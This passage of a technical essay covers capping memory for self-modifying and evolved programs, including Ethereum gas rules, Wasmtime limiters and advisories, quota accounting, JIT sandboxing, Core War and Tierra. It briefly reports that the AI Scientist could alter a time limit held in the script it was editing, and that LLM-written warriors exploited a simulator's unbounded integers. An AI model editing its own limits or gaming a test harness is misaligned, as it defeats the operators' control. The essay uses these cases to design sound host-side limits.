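Eviction then serves as garbage collection, since an object that nothing refers to has no income. It also removes circular garbage that spans several machines, which is hard for ordinary collectors. Suppose three companies' machines each hold one object, the objects refer to one another in a circle, and nobody else uses them. No single machine has enough information to identify them as garbage, and the companies may not trust one another enough to move them all to one place. Under rent, the circle receives no money from outside, so its objects eventually can't pay and are evicted.

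*Incentive Engineering* acknowledges that if several clients need the same object, each has a reason to let the others pay the retainer. It also acknowledges that the overhead of charging explicit rent would be too high for very small objects, so a large program would have to manage those objects by conventional means.

### What Ethereum charges for memory

Ethereum, a blockchain, is the largest metered system in use. Its computers, called nodes, all run the same programs and must agree on the results. Anyone can publish a program, called a contract, or pay to have the nodes run one. The Ethereum virtual machine (EVM) executes contracts and charges for each instruction in units called *gas*. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit. If the gas runs out, the EVM undoes the transaction's changes, but the sender still pays.

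A contract's working memory starts empty and grows in 32-byte words. The total price of a words is

3a + ⌊a²/512⌋ gas

where the brackets mean rounding down. A contract that already has some memory pays only the difference between the old total and the new one, and it can overwrite words it has paid for at no extra memory charge. The charge depends on the highest address the contract touches. Writing one word at the very end of the first mebibyte therefore buys everything below it as well. That is 32,768 words, and the sum is

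3 × 32,768 + 32,768²/512 = 98,304 + 2,097,152 = 2,195,456 gas.

For small amounts, the price is nearly proportional to size. The squared part of the price exceeds the linear part above 48 KiB, and by 1 MiB each further word costs 131 gas instead of 3. Cooper and Zhou (2025) note in *EIP-7923*, a proposal to change the rule, that 64 KB, the memory of a home computer from the early 1980s, costs 14,336 gas. At 1 MiB, a program uses sixteen times as much memory and pays 153 times as much gas.

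The EVM avoids the problem of underpriced string joins because its instructions work on fixed 32-byte values. Anything longer has to go into memory, where the charge depends on length.

### How much memory one transaction can hold

Since December 2025, no transaction may have a gas limit above 16,777,216, or 2²⁴. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), in *EIP-7825*, proposed the cap because a single transaction could previously use all the gas available to a block, the batch of transactions that nodes process together. They wanted to make attacks harder and the time needed to check a block more predictable, but the cap also limits how much memory a transaction can use.

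A transaction pays 21,000 gas before it does anything, which leaves G = 16,756,216. Setting 3a + a²/512 equal to G and solving for a gives

a = √(512G + 768²) − 768 ≈ 91,859 words,

or about 2.8 MiB. This costs 16,756,193 gas, and the remaining 23 are enough for the instructions that trigger the purchase. Because of the square root, four times the gas would buy only about twice the memory.

But a contract can call another contract, or itself, and each call gets fresh memory at the low starting price. Allocating 1 MiB in one call costs 2,195,456 gas, while allocating 64 KiB in each of sixteen calls costs 229,376 gas in total, plus a small fee per call. To hold the full 1 MiB at once, each call must be made from inside the previous one, because the EVM frees a call's memory when the call returns.

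Another rule limits nesting by letting a call pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. The caller can't use the rest until the inner call returns, and by then the inner call's memory is gone. So each level of nesting leaves less gas for the levels below. A transaction at the cap can nest about 500 calls if they do almost nothing else, according to a formula in EIP-7686, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal. If each call also allocates 128 KiB of memory, which uses 45,056 gas, the transaction can hold 122 calls open at once, with 15.25 MiB in total. Giving more memory to the outer calls, which have more gas, raises the total to about 18 MiB at best, more than six times what a single call can allocate.

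Published estimates of this maximum disagree. Cooper and Zhou say that a transaction with 30 million gas can hold 54 MB by taking 256 KB in each call. That seems too high, because under the 63/64 rule the gas runs out after about 88 such calls, which together hold 22 MiB. Category Labs' *MIP-3* (2025) gives a limit of at least 26 MB, which fits the best division of 30 million gas. The disagreement supports Cooper and Zhou's complaint that finding the bound means solving an optimisation problem.

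A few tens of mebibytes are no danger to a server that executes one transaction at a time, but a host that runs many at once may need that much for each. Ethereum's next upgrade will let nodes process transactions in parallel, and sixteen transactions that each use the maximum memory would together need just under 300 MiB. Companies that answer queries about Ethereum also run contract code without adding a transaction to the chain, and Cooper and Zhou note that these companies may allow far more gas for it. With a hundred times the gas, each query in progress could use roughly ten times the memory.

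### Proposals to replace the quadratic rule

Cooper and Zhou want to charge 100 gas for each 4,096-byte page the first time a call touches it, with the first page free. In their measurements on a 2019 processor, allocating a new page took one to two microseconds, or 50 to 100 gas at that machine's speed. A contract would pay only for pages it touches, so a compiler could put the stack at one end of the address range and the heap at the other, as compilers for ordinary machines do. Under the present rule, the gap between them would incur a very large fee. A separate cap would limit memory for the whole transaction to 64 MiB.

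EIP-7686 keeps the price of 3 gas per word, removes the quadratic term and ties memory to the gas limit, so that a transaction with N gas can use at most N bytes. A call that uses 1 MiB must have received at least 1,048,576 gas, but only 98,304 of that is charged for the memory.

Category Labs develops Monad, a separate blockchain that runs Ethereum contracts. Monad's memory rule, which has final status, charges half a gas per word and limits each transaction to 8 MB of memory. Category Labs found that past Ethereum transactions used about 2 KB on average and 2 MB at most.

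| Rule | Gas for 64 KiB in one call | Gas for 1 MiB | Gas for 8 MiB | Most a transaction can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum today | 14,336 | 2,195,456 | 135,004,160 (above the cap) | About 18 MiB |
| EIP-7923 | 1,500 | 25,500 | 204,700 | 64 MiB |
| EIP-7686 | 6,144 | 98,304 | 786,432 | 16 MiB |
| MIP-3, on Monad | 1,024 | 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 MiB |

Under all three alternatives, memory costs so little that the cap limits its use far more than the price does. In the forum thread *EIP-7923*, yoavw objected that some transactions bundle requests from many users, and the first user's code could take nearly all of the 64 MiB and make everyone else's fail. Gas is also a shared budget, but a contract can check how much is left and limit how much each call receives. The proposal doesn't let contracts do either for memory. yoavw would prefer a separate price for each resource.

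The reply was that a price is a poor model of memory use, because using more "does not cost any resources, until you hit OOM". This seems right about a single machine, and it is the reason quotas suit memory better than they suit processor time. The starvation problem is also smaller than the objection suggests, because in the proposal's sample code a call's pages are subtracted from the count when it returns, so a finished request can't starve the next one. An outer contract that is still running can starve the requests it makes, however, and those requests can't detect this beforehand.

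Ethereum's developers have adopted neither proposal. Silva and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8007*, list both as declined for Glamsterdam, the next upgrade. Beiko, Stokes and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-8081*, list EIP-7923 as also declined for Hegotá, the upgrade after that. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) explains that Glamsterdam already changes many gas prices, and that the developers should see the effects on the live network before they change more. *How Hegotá should approach gas repricing* supports linear pricing with an explicit bound but expresses doubt that the benefit justifies including it in Hegotá.

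Glamsterdam may not reach the live network for a long time. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that developers had set no date for that step by late November 2026. The upgrade will barely change the calculations above. It lowers the opening charge to 15,000 gas for a call that transfers no money, and the 6,000 gas saved would let a single call use another 512 bytes of memory.

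### When the price is wrong

A meter protects the host only to the extent that its prices match the work each instruction requires. In September and October 2016, attackers slowed Ethereum badly by flooding it with transactions whose instructions used little gas but required a lot of work, mostly reads from disk. In October the developers raised the price of reading the size of another contract's code from 20 gas to 700, and of reading a stored value from 50 to 200. The same upgrade introduced the 63/64 rule.

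The first of these attacks, on 18 September, crashed nodes running Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, by making them run out of memory. The cause was a bug in Geth, so changing the price list would not have properly fixed it. Gas covers the memory that the EVM's rules give to a contract, but not the memory that the software implementing those rules needs for itself.

Daniel Perez and Benjamin Livshits looked for mispricing systematically in *Broken Metre* (2020). They compared the gas that contracts used with the processor time and memory they took, and found little correlation. They then used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and mutates candidates, to find contracts that did the most work for their gas. These contracts ran on average about 200 times slower, per unit of gas, than typical ones. A search can therefore find mispricing without any understanding of its cause.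 The same is likely to happen on a host that meters evolved programs and rewards them for using little of their budget.

Memory is hard to price partly because access times change with the hardware and the software. Cooper and Zhou measured 1.8 nanoseconds for a random read within 2 MB and 40 within 4 GB. On a newer processor, a participant in the forum thread measured 3.6 nanoseconds within 2.5 MB and 5.5 within 4 GB. The tests differed in detail, but a price based on the first set would include a large surcharge for scattered reads, and one based on the second would include almost none. An earlier draft of EIP-7923 included such a surcharge, which Cooper and Zhou later removed.

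Silva and Dietrichs report that Ethereum's prices for operations are still often wrong, with large differences in running time per unit of gas. They also describe a case where faster software made the existing prices right. Developers had planned to raise the prices of several computing instructions in the Glamsterdam upgrade. When they repeated the measurements with software that could process transactions in parallel, every instruction they examined met the speed target at its existing price, so they dropped the increases.

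A cap can limit the damage where a price is hard to get right. Until December 2025, Ethereum's built-in function for modular exponentiation, an operation common in cryptography, accepted numbers of almost any length, and developers found its cost hard to predict. It now rejects any input longer than 1,024 bytes. Similarly, a cap on memory limits how much a contract can take even if the price per byte is ten times too low.

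### WebAssembly separates memory from work

WebAssembly puts no price on memory. A program has a *linear memory*, a continuous range of bytes that starts at address zero. It is divided into 64 KiB pages, each sixteen times the size of an ordinary page. The program declares how many pages it needs to start with and can also declare a maximum.

To get more memory, a WebAssembly program executes the memory.grow instruction with a number of pages. If the request succeeds, the instruction returns the old size, and the new pages contain zeroes. If it fails, the instruction returns −1 and the program keeps running. The WebAssembly standard lets a host refuse a request even when the program is below its declared maximum, so the host can apply its own quota. A program that checks the result can then free some data or finish early. Programs on Linux often can't respond this way, because overcommit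 lets an allocation succeed even when there isn't enough memory to back it.

A program can reuse linear memory it has finished with, but it can't return pages to the host, so the host has to plan for the largest size the program has reached. The host recovers the memory only when it discards the whole program. This hardly matters for candidates that run for a few seconds, but a service that needs 2 GiB for one large request keeps those 2 GiB for as long as it runs.

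With 32-bit addresses, one memory can't exceed 65,536 pages, or 4 GiB. Version 3.0 of the standard, released in September 2025, added 64-bit memories with a theoretical limit of 16 exbibytes. Browsers limit each one to 16 GiB. For a server that accepts 64-bit programs, the theoretical limit is too high to be useful, so the server has to set its own. Version 3.0 also lets a program have several memories, so even with 32-bit addresses a program can now use more than 4 GiB in total.

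Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime for servers, has three mechanisms for limiting programs. All three are off by default, and each covers something the others don't.

Wasmtime controls memory through a *resource limiter*, code that the host supplies and Wasmtime calls whenever a program creates a memory or tries to enlarge one. The limiter receives the current and requested sizes and either allows or refuses the growth. Wasmtime includes a ready-made limiter, but its size limit applies to each memory separately, and by default it lets a program group have 10,000 memories. A limit of 64 MiB per memory would therefore allow 625 GiB in total. To limit the total, an operator has to lower the number of memories allowed as well, or write a limiter that adds up the sizes. Neither the ready-made limiter nor a custom one counts memory that the host itself allocates on a program's behalf.

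*Fuel* is Wasmtime's version of gas. Most instructions use one unit, and the program stops when it runs out. The same program with the same input always stops at the same instruction, which helps researchers repeat experiments exactly. But counting nearly every instruction as one unit repeats the mistake in the string example. Growing memory by ten thousand pages uses about as much fuel as adding two numbers, so a fuel limit without a resource limiter doesn't effectively restrict memory use.

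*Epochs* limit running time with less work than subtracting from a fuel balance. The host increases a counter at regular intervals, say every ten milliseconds. The compiled program compares the counter with a deadline at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop, and stops once the deadline has passed. Chris Fallin, who added epochs to Wasmtime in early 2022, found them about twice as fast as fuel on some workloads, including a JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. But the stopping point depends on how fast the machine is running, so two runs of the same candidate can end differently.

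A host that breeds or tests programs would normally combine the limiter with either fuel or epochs. Fuel seems worth its overhead if results have to be reproducible, but epochs are enough if the host only needs to stop endless loops. Neither can interrupt a program while it waits inside a function the host provides, so those functions need their own time limits.

### Paying once and paying for as long as it is held

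Ethereum charges for working memory once, when a call acquires it. A contract pays the same for 1 MiB whether it finishes straight away or keeps the memory until the end of the transaction. This is acceptable because the contract must also pay for every further instruction from the same gas budget, which limits how long it can hold the memory.

The same approach works badly for data that outlives the program. A contract can also write to permanent storage, which every node must keep. A new 32-byte entry costs 20,000 gas today, and the contract can then leave it there for decades without paying more. Glamsterdam will raise the price to 97,920 gas, but it will still be a single payment.

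Ethereum encourages contracts to clear storage entries by refunding part of the gas when they do. *How Hegotá should approach gas repricing* estimates that contracts clear about 525,000 entries a day, which saves 11.4 GiB a year. But the refund also gave people a reason to store junk. Schemes such as GasToken filled storage when gas was cheap and cleared it when gas was expensive, using the refund to pay for part of an expensive transaction. Hegotá may abolish these refunds. Rent would not create this incentive, because owners would pay more the longer they kept an entry.

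*Resource Management in the Mungi Single-Address-Space Operating System* (Heiser, Lam and Russell, 1998) describes an operating system that collects rent from bank accounts for the disk space that objects occupy. The rate rises automatically as free space runs low, which pushes users to delete what they no longer need. The system does the accounting separately from operations on the objects, so charging rent doesn't slow those operations down.

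Rent alone can't keep a host from running out of memory, because it doesn't cap how much a program holds at once. Suppose a program pays one unit per second for each gibibyte it holds, and has a budget of 3,600 units. It can hold 1 GiB for an hour, or 64 GiB for 56 seconds, which is long enough to bring down a machine with 64 GiB of memory. A one-off charge does limit the peak, as Haskell's counter does, but it ignores how long the program holds the memory. A host that runs long jobs can charge rent to discourage hoarding, but it still needs a quota to limit peak use.

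## What must a virtual machine count when the program rewrites itself?

A quota limits a self-modifying program only if no version of the program can change the quota and every version's memory use counts towards it. A virtual machine can enforce this without understanding the new code. It has to store its count where the program can't write, check each request against the quota before allocating memory, count code as well as data, and count the memory each copy uses towards the quota of the program that created it.

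### Keeping the count out of reach

The AI Scientist's time limit seems to have been in the script that the model was editing, and a memory limit there would have been just as easy to raise. The limit and the counter should therefore be in memory that the program cannot write to. The register that holds a guest's memory size in Popek and Goldberg's machine has this protection.

Monty, an interpreter made by the software company Pydantic to run untrusted Python code, also treats its own worker processes as untrusted. According to Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, a host that limits a worker's processor time on its own machine reads the time used from the operating system instead of trusting the worker's report. A host can also save a Monty session, including some of its limits, and restore it later. If, when restoring the session, the host sets a limit on the number of calls to the host, the smaller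 of that limit and the saved one applies, so a worker can't loosen the limit by reporting a higher one.

A virtual machine has to check the memory budget before it allocates, because one instruction can request many times the whole budget. When Monty can predict the size of a result from the inputs, it does so first and refuses any result above 100 KB that won't fit in the remaining budget. Raising an integer to a power needs room for intermediate values, so Monty multiplies its size estimate for that operation by four. With a limit of 10 million bytes, the 15-character shift that produces a 1 GiB integer would fail before it used any memory. For a list that grows one element at a time, Monty instead checks the budget whenever the list's buffer must grow.

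Some operations still get past these checks. Pydantic's companion document, *Resource limits*, describes two further barriers. The interpreter compares memory use with the configured limit at regular checkpoints, and if a program has exceeded the limit, the interpreter stops it with an error that the program can't catch. The memory allocator also has a ceiling a few mebibytes above that limit, and if a program reaches it between checkpoints, the whole worker process terminates. Pydantic relies on the ceiling for safety and regards the interpreter's checks as a way to give ordinary programs a clean error.

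### Why code counts as data

Code takes up memory, and a program can store data in its code. A generated function might consist almost entirely of one long text constant. If the virtual machine counted data but not code, a program that had reached its memory limit could keep storing text in new functions.

Monty counts compiled code towards the memory limit, including code that a program creates with eval or exec, the Python functions that run text as code. Once this code starts running, its source and compiled form stay in memory for the rest of the session. If a program rewrites itself through exec and each version takes up 50 KB, a 10 MB limit stops it by about the 200th version, even though it uses only one version at a time. Counting the old versions is fair because they do occupy memory, but a long-running self-modifying program needs a way to discard them.

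### A small interpreter

The following interpreter runs programs that can allocate memory, write new code and start other programs. The host sets aside M bytes for these programs, separate from the memory it needs itself. For each program p, the host keeps two numbers that p cannot access: `held`, the bytes p occupies, and `unused`, the bytes p may still request. Their sum is p's budget. H is the size of the host's entry for one block of memory, and R is the size of its records for one program.

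```
charge(p, n):
    if n > p.unused: return false
    p.unused = p.unused - n
    p.held   = p.held + n
    return true

ALLOCATE(p, n):
    if not charge(p, n + H): return -1
    return a new data block of n bytes

WRITE_CODE(p, text):
    if not charge(p, length(text) + H): return -1
    return a new code block holding a copy of text

SPAWN(p, code, share):
    cost = length(code) + H + R
    if share < cost or share > p.unused: return -1
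    p.unused = p.unused - share
    c = new program with unused = share - cost, held = cost
    copy code into c and start it
```

WRITE_CODE creates a second block of code and leaves the running code unchanged. The program later jumps to the new block. This interpreter executes the text directly. If it compiled the text first, it would also have to count the compiled form.

When a program releases a block, the host frees it and moves the charge from `held` back to `unused`. When a program ends, the host frees everything the program held and adds the program's whole budget to its parent's `unused`, or to the host's pool if the parent has already ended.

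Let *pool* be the part of M that the host has not given to any program. At every moment,

pool + Σ (unusedₚ + heldₚ) = M

where the sum runs over all living programs and no term is negative. At the start there are no programs, so pool = M. The host starts the first program by moving part of the pool into its budget, which leaves the total unchanged. After that:

- ALLOCATE and WRITE_CODE move the same number of bytes from `unused` to `held`. The test in charge keeps `unused` from falling below zero.
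- SPAWN reduces the parent's budget by `share`. The child's budget is (share − cost) + cost, which is also `share`.
- Releasing a block moves bytes from `held` to `unused`, and a program's end moves its budget to its parent or the pool.
- A refused request changes nothing.

Each operation preserves the equation, so the equation holds after any sequence of them. Neither the total of the programs' budgets nor the memory they occupy can therefore exceed M. This argument doesn't depend on what the code does, so it also applies to code created after the host started. A proof about the program's own text would become invalid after the first rewrite.

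The proof does rely on the host doing the arithmetic correctly. The host must reject negative sizes, because allocating minus one million bytes would add a million to `unused`. It must also ensure that n + H can't exceed the largest number the machine can store and wrap round to a small one. Finally, it must do the test and the subtraction in a single step, or two threads of one program could both pass the test before the host subtracted either allocation.

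### Sixteen mebibytes for every copy

If one line is changed so that SPAWN gives each child a new 16 MiB instead of taking the child's share from its parent, every program still has a limit and every check still works. But each SPAWN adds 16 MiB to the left side of the equation without changing the right side.

Suppose every program makes two copies of itself. Each program's code and the host's records for it take up 16 KiB, and the original program starts with 16 MiB. In the correct version, each parent splits what it has left equally between its two children.

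| Generation | Programs | Correct version: budget of each at birth | Correct version: generation's total | Fresh 16 MiB each: generation's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 MiB | 16 MiB | 16 MiB |
| 1 | 2 | 7.99 MiB | 15.98 MiB | 32 MiB |
| 5 | 32 | 496 KiB | 15.5 MiB | 512 MiB |
| 9 | 512 | 16 KiB | 8 MiB | 8 GiB |
| 10 | 1,024, or none in the correct version | – | – | 16 GiB |

If each copy gets a fresh budget, the tenth generation alone may claim 16 GiB, and all the generations together nearly 32 GiB. In the correct version, a program in the ninth generation starts with just enough memory for its own code and records, so it can't make a copy. By then 1,023 programs are alive, and their budgets add up to the original 16 MiB.

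The faulty rule resembles Linux's address-space limit, which starts a new count for every process. Kernels that pass quotas from parent to child, such as Genode, follow the correct rule. The difference matters most in artificial-life systems such as Tierra, where every program normally copies itself.

Under the correct rule, a parent that gives its children too little may not have more to give later, and a child with a large budget may leave most of it unused while its parent runs short. A host could instead let children draw on their parent's remaining budget as needed, as nested cgroups do. The total would stay within the same bound, but one child could use up the budget and leave none for the others.

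### Checking machine code as it changes

The small interpreter reads one instruction at a time, which is slow. Fast language VMs use a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns a program into machine code while the program runs. The processor executes this code directly, so no interpreter handles its writes to memory.

Native Client was a sandbox in Google's Chrome browser that ran machine code from websites. Google later abandoned it in favor of WebAssembly. Before running a program, Native Client checked that no instruction crossed from one 32-byte block into the next and that jumps to computed addresses could land only at the start of a block. Guard instructions or limits in the processor kept memory accesses within the program's data region. The check was valid only if the code did not change afterwards, which ruled out JIT compilers.

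Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code*, removed that restriction. In their version, a program still can't write to its own code region. It prepares new machine code in ordinary data memory and calls the sandbox's trusted runtime, which then does the following:

1. It checks that the destination is in the code region and begins at a block boundary.
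2. It copies the new code into private memory, so that the program can't change the code during the check.
3. It validates the copy by the same rules as the original program.
4. It checks that the destination is unused and reserves it, in a single step.
5. It copies the code into place, with an instruction that halts the program at the start of each block until the rest of the code has arrived.

A second call replaces existing instructions. The new code must be the same size as the old, with every instruction boundary in the same place and every guard intact. The runtime therefore needs to check only the blocks that changed and the places they jump to. A third call deletes code. The runtime does not reuse the space until every thread has called into the runtime at least once, because a sleeping thread might otherwise wake up in the middle of an unrelated instruction. Until then, the call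 returns an error code and the program can do other work.

Ansel and colleagues designed this to stop programs from escaping, but it also limits memory. The size of the code region is fixed before the program starts, so a program that keeps generating code has to delete some or stop. It can't get around this limit by putting code in its data region, because the processor won't execute anything there.

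To test the system, the researchers adapted the JavaScript engine V8 and Mono, which runs C# programs. JavaScript benchmarks ran 28 per cent slower on average on 32-bit processors and 51 per cent slower on 64-bit ones. For C#, the slowdowns were 2 and 21 per cent. In the V8 tests, checking modified code accounted for only about 2 per cent on 32-bit and 5 per cent on 64-bit machines, although the researchers treat this breakdown as an estimate because the sources of slowdown overlap. Most of the slowdown came from the guards and from the padding that keeps instructions within their blocks. A sandbox that confines memory accesses differently might avoid much of that slowdown and still check new code.

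Forbidding modification would have slowed programs much more. V8 stores the locations of object properties in its machine code and updates them as the program runs. When the researchers turned this off in ordinary V8, the benchmarks took about twelve times as long.

Frequent rewriting can still slow a program down. When the researchers moved to a newer version of V8 that rewrites code more aggressively, one benchmark took 22 times as long inside the sandbox as outside it. They made V8 wait longer before rewriting a function and changed how some jumps worked, which cut the slowdown to 31 per cent.

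In the Mono work, the researchers also stored data as code. Native Client allows only instructions in the code region, but Mono sometimes needs a constant next to the code that uses it, so they placed such constants inside valid instructions that never run. This was harmless, but any program could store data the same way, and only the fixed size of the region limits how much.

### New code that has to go through the host

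WebAssembly and Ethereum take a simpler approach, because neither allows running code to change at all.

A WebAssembly program's code is stored outside its linear memory. The program calls functions by number and has no address for reading or writing their instructions. To run new code, it must pass the bytes to the host, which compiles them into a new module and creates an *instance*, or running copy, of that module. In a browser, JavaScript provides this service. On a server, the service exists only if the operator adds it, and it is a natural place to check the size of new code and refuse code that is too large.

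Wasmtime keeps related instances in a *store*, which by default can hold 10,000. According to Wasmtime's *Trait ResourceLimiter*, creating an instance beyond that limit fails. Wasmtime removes instances only when it discards the whole store, so if a program loads each new version of itself as a new instance, the old versions still count toward the limit even if the program no longer needs them. A host that expects many rewrites can periodically start a new store and copy the program's data into it.

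On Ethereum, a contract can create another contract but can't edit its own code. Storing the new code uses 200 gas per byte today, and the EVM rejects code longer than 24,576 bytes. Storing code of that size uses 4,915,200 gas, so one transaction can store at most three such contracts under the current gas cap. Developers who want to be able to update a contract usually have it forward each call to a second contract, which they can replace by changing the address stored in the first.

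A program can still run new code without going through the host if it includes its own interpreter, such as a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The new code is then stored in linear memory, which the quota already covers.

### Memory that the limits miss

In the small interpreter, H and R include the host's own records, so the count is complete. Real systems are much larger, and the host often uses memory on a program's behalf without counting that memory toward the program's limit.

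A Java virtual machine's usual memory setting limits only the heap. Compiled machine code goes into a separate cache, which can grow to 240 MB on common 64-bit configurations. Class descriptions go into another area, Metaspace, which has no limit by default. An ordinary program loads a fixed set of classes, so Metaspace soon stops growing, but a program that generates new classes as it runs can keep enlarging it. Operators who run self-modifying programs should use Java's setting to cap Metaspace.

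Compiling also takes memory. Wasmtime's developers treat it as a vulnerability if a running program can exhaust the host's memory, but Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* excludes exhaustion during compilation, though the developers still want to fix such bugs. That is reasonable for a host that compiles each program once, before it has any work to lose. A host that accepts new code from running programs compiles repeatedly, and should do so in a separate process with its own memory limit. The Go playground's compiler ran out of memory before a visitor's program had started. Monty doesn't count the memory used by its parser's stack, so it checks any source longer than 4 KiB for excessive nesting before parsing it.

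Garbage collection adds further overhead. A collector that marks which objects are in use, with one bit for every 8 bytes of heap, needs 64 MiB of mark bits for a 4 GiB heap. Allocators also leave gaps between blocks. Monty counts the bytes that a program requests, so the worker uses somewhat more memory than Monty counts. Pydantic recommends leaving some headroom and also setting an operating system limit.

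A runtime's own limits also don't cover the kernel's records of threads, open files and network connections. A cgroup counts many of these records, which is another reason to put a language runtime inside one.

### Buffers the host allocates for its guests

Programs also use memory indirectly when the host reads a file for them, opens a connection or returns a result. Wasmtime's resource limiter does not count this memory, Wasmtime's own records about the program, or *shared memories*, which several threads can use at once.

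In February 2026, Wasmtime's developers disclosed that programs could exploit part of this gap through WASI, the set of functions that gives WebAssembly programs access to files, clocks, networks and other services. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) reproduces their advisory. Programs could collect handles, which are references to open files and other host objects, without limit. Some functions also made the host create buffers or copies whose size the program controlled. If the host ran out of memory, the process would normally abort, ending every other program it was running.

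The developers warned that closing any one of these routes would not solve the problem, so they added several limits. Version 42 limits a program to one million handles, 128 MiB copied to the host per call, 64 MiB per request for random data, and 32 KiB of headers per web request.

Older versions received the same settings in updates, but with much higher defaults. The Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, chose values such as 2 GiB to avoid breaking existing programs. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-27204 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, those updates don't prevent the problem in their default configuration.

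Even the stricter defaults don't guarantee a safe total, because the 128 MiB limit applies to each call. If a hundred programs each copied the maximum at once, the host would need 12.5 GiB. An operator has to multiply the limit by the number of programs that run at the same time and include the result in the host's share of memory.

Later advisories from 2026 describe other things that Wasmtime failed to count or handle:

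- Docker's *CVE-2026-54786* describes an operation on open files that updated the program's list of files but not the host's. The host therefore kept resources that the program no longer had, and released them only when it discarded the whole store.
- RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* concerns a newer version of WASI, in which a program could again control the size of a buffer on the host. It affected only releases from version 46 onwards, so the mistake came back several versions after the February limits. Versions 46.0.3 and 47.0.4 fixed it.
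- GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* includes a failure in the size calculation itself. Wasmtime correctly detected that the size of a very large table was too big for the machine's arithmetic, but responded by crashing instead of refusing the request.

Most of the mistakes arose because each host function allocated its own memory and its developers had to remember to limit it. Monty reduces this risk inside its workers by counting memory at the allocator, which handles nearly all of the interpreter's memory requests. The count would include a buffer that a developer forgot to limit. This works because each worker runs one session at a time, so the host doesn't have to work out which program a buffer belongs to.

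Monty can't count memory on the host's side in this way. When a result leaves the sandbox, the worker briefly holds about three copies of it, so the largest single result is about a third of the memory limit. What the host then stores doesn't count toward that limit, and Pydantic caps each kind of storage separately. The default cap on printed output is 10 MiB, which addresses the problem the Go playground's Recorder may have had. Files that the host keeps in memory for a program can take up 50 MB. A program with a 10 MB limit could therefore take up about 70 MB if the host collected its output and gave it such files, not counting messages between the worker and the host.

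### Disk space and process counts

A memory limit doesn't restrict how much a program writes to disk. The kernel charges a cgroup for a file's contents while they are in memory, but after writing them to disk, it can discard the copy in memory and remove the charge. A program with a 1 GiB memory limit can therefore fill a terabyte of disk, as the AI Scientist's checkpoints nearly did. Preventing this requires a disk quota or a separate fixed-size volume. The number of files needs a limit too, because many filesystems can hold only a fixed number of files, however small.

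Most systems also need a separate limit on the number of processes. The small interpreter keeps the number of programs down by charging for each program's records. Linux also charges for much of the memory behind each process, but a bare fork bomb can use up the host's process slots while still far below its memory limit. The cgroup setting pids.max limits the total number of processes and threads in a group and its descendants. Once the group reaches that limit, any attempt to start another fails with an error code.

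## How have systems that breed or search for programs kept them within memory?

Early artificial-life systems put all their programs into one fixed-size block of memory. Genetic programming, which breeds programs to solve a given problem, caps the size of each program and of the values it computes. Searches led by language models run ordinary code and stop any candidate that exceeds a limit. In each case the limit also affects what the search finds, because a program the host stops usually counts as a failure and leaves no descendants.

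### Core War and its 8,000 cells

Core War is a programming game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984. Its programs, called warriors, compete inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory, called the core, is a ring of cells that each hold one instruction. A warrior tries to crash its opponents and be the last one running. Code and data share the core, so warriors can rewrite themselves and one another.

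A warrior can't exhaust the core, because the warriors' language, Redcode, has no instruction for requesting memory. A warrior that keeps copying itself only overwrites more cells, and an address past the end of the core wraps around to the start. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a core of 8,000 cells, warriors of at most 100 instructions and battles of at most 80,000 steps. It allowed each warrior up to 8,000 threads at once. A warrior executes one instruction per step however many threads it has, so a fork bomb in Core War slows down only itself. With 8,000 threads, a warrior could run each one only about ten times in a battle.

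Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify the warriors. In one experiment they ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones.

The researchers also had to change the simulator, because some of the model's warriors exploited cases such as exponential growth that produced "astronomically large integers". Under Core War's usual rules, arithmetic wraps round at the size of the core, so no number in an 8,000-cell core can exceed 7,999. The simulator was written in Python, where integers can have any length, and it apparently didn't always wrap them. A fixed number of cells limits memory only if each cell also has a fixed size. Kumar and colleagues consider it impossible for generated code to execute outside the simulator. That seems right, but a huge integer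 takes up the host's memory even if no code does.

### Tierra's soup and its reaper

Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer for programs that copy themselves and evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray thought it unwise to evolve such programs in the machine code of a real computer, because they might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate as their code kept changing. Programs on a virtual computer are no more dangerous than a text file, because they are only data to the real machine.

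Ray's other reason was that real machine code is brittle, so almost any random change breaks a program. He designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerates mutation better. He acknowledged that programs in real machine code might be too brittle to evolve much, which would make the danger of escape moot.

Tierra's memory, called the soup, was usually 60,000 bytes, with one instruction per byte. A run starts with a single program of 80 instructions that only copies itself. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs and their unfinished copies fill 80 per cent of the soup.

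At that point a part of Tierra's operating system called the reaper starts killing programs to free their memory. It keeps them in a queue, where newborn programs join at the bottom, and kills the one at the top. A program that causes an error moves up one place, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors, and successfully executing certain difficult instructions can move it down. Old and faulty programs therefore tend to die first, whereas Linux's OOM killer chooses mainly by size.

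In Tierra, each program can write to at most two blocks of memory, its own and one for the copy it is making. When the copy is complete, the parent loses the right to write to it and can request another block. Tierra refuses any request for more than a few times the program's own size, a limit set by MaxMalMult. Without this limit, one mutant that requested all of the memory could cause the reaper to kill every other program to make room.

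The log of a run in *Tierra.doc*, the simulator's manual (Ray, 1998), shows that births and deaths balance once the soup (the memory that holds the programs) is full. In one stretch of a million instructions, 880 programs were born and 881 died, leaving 376 alive.

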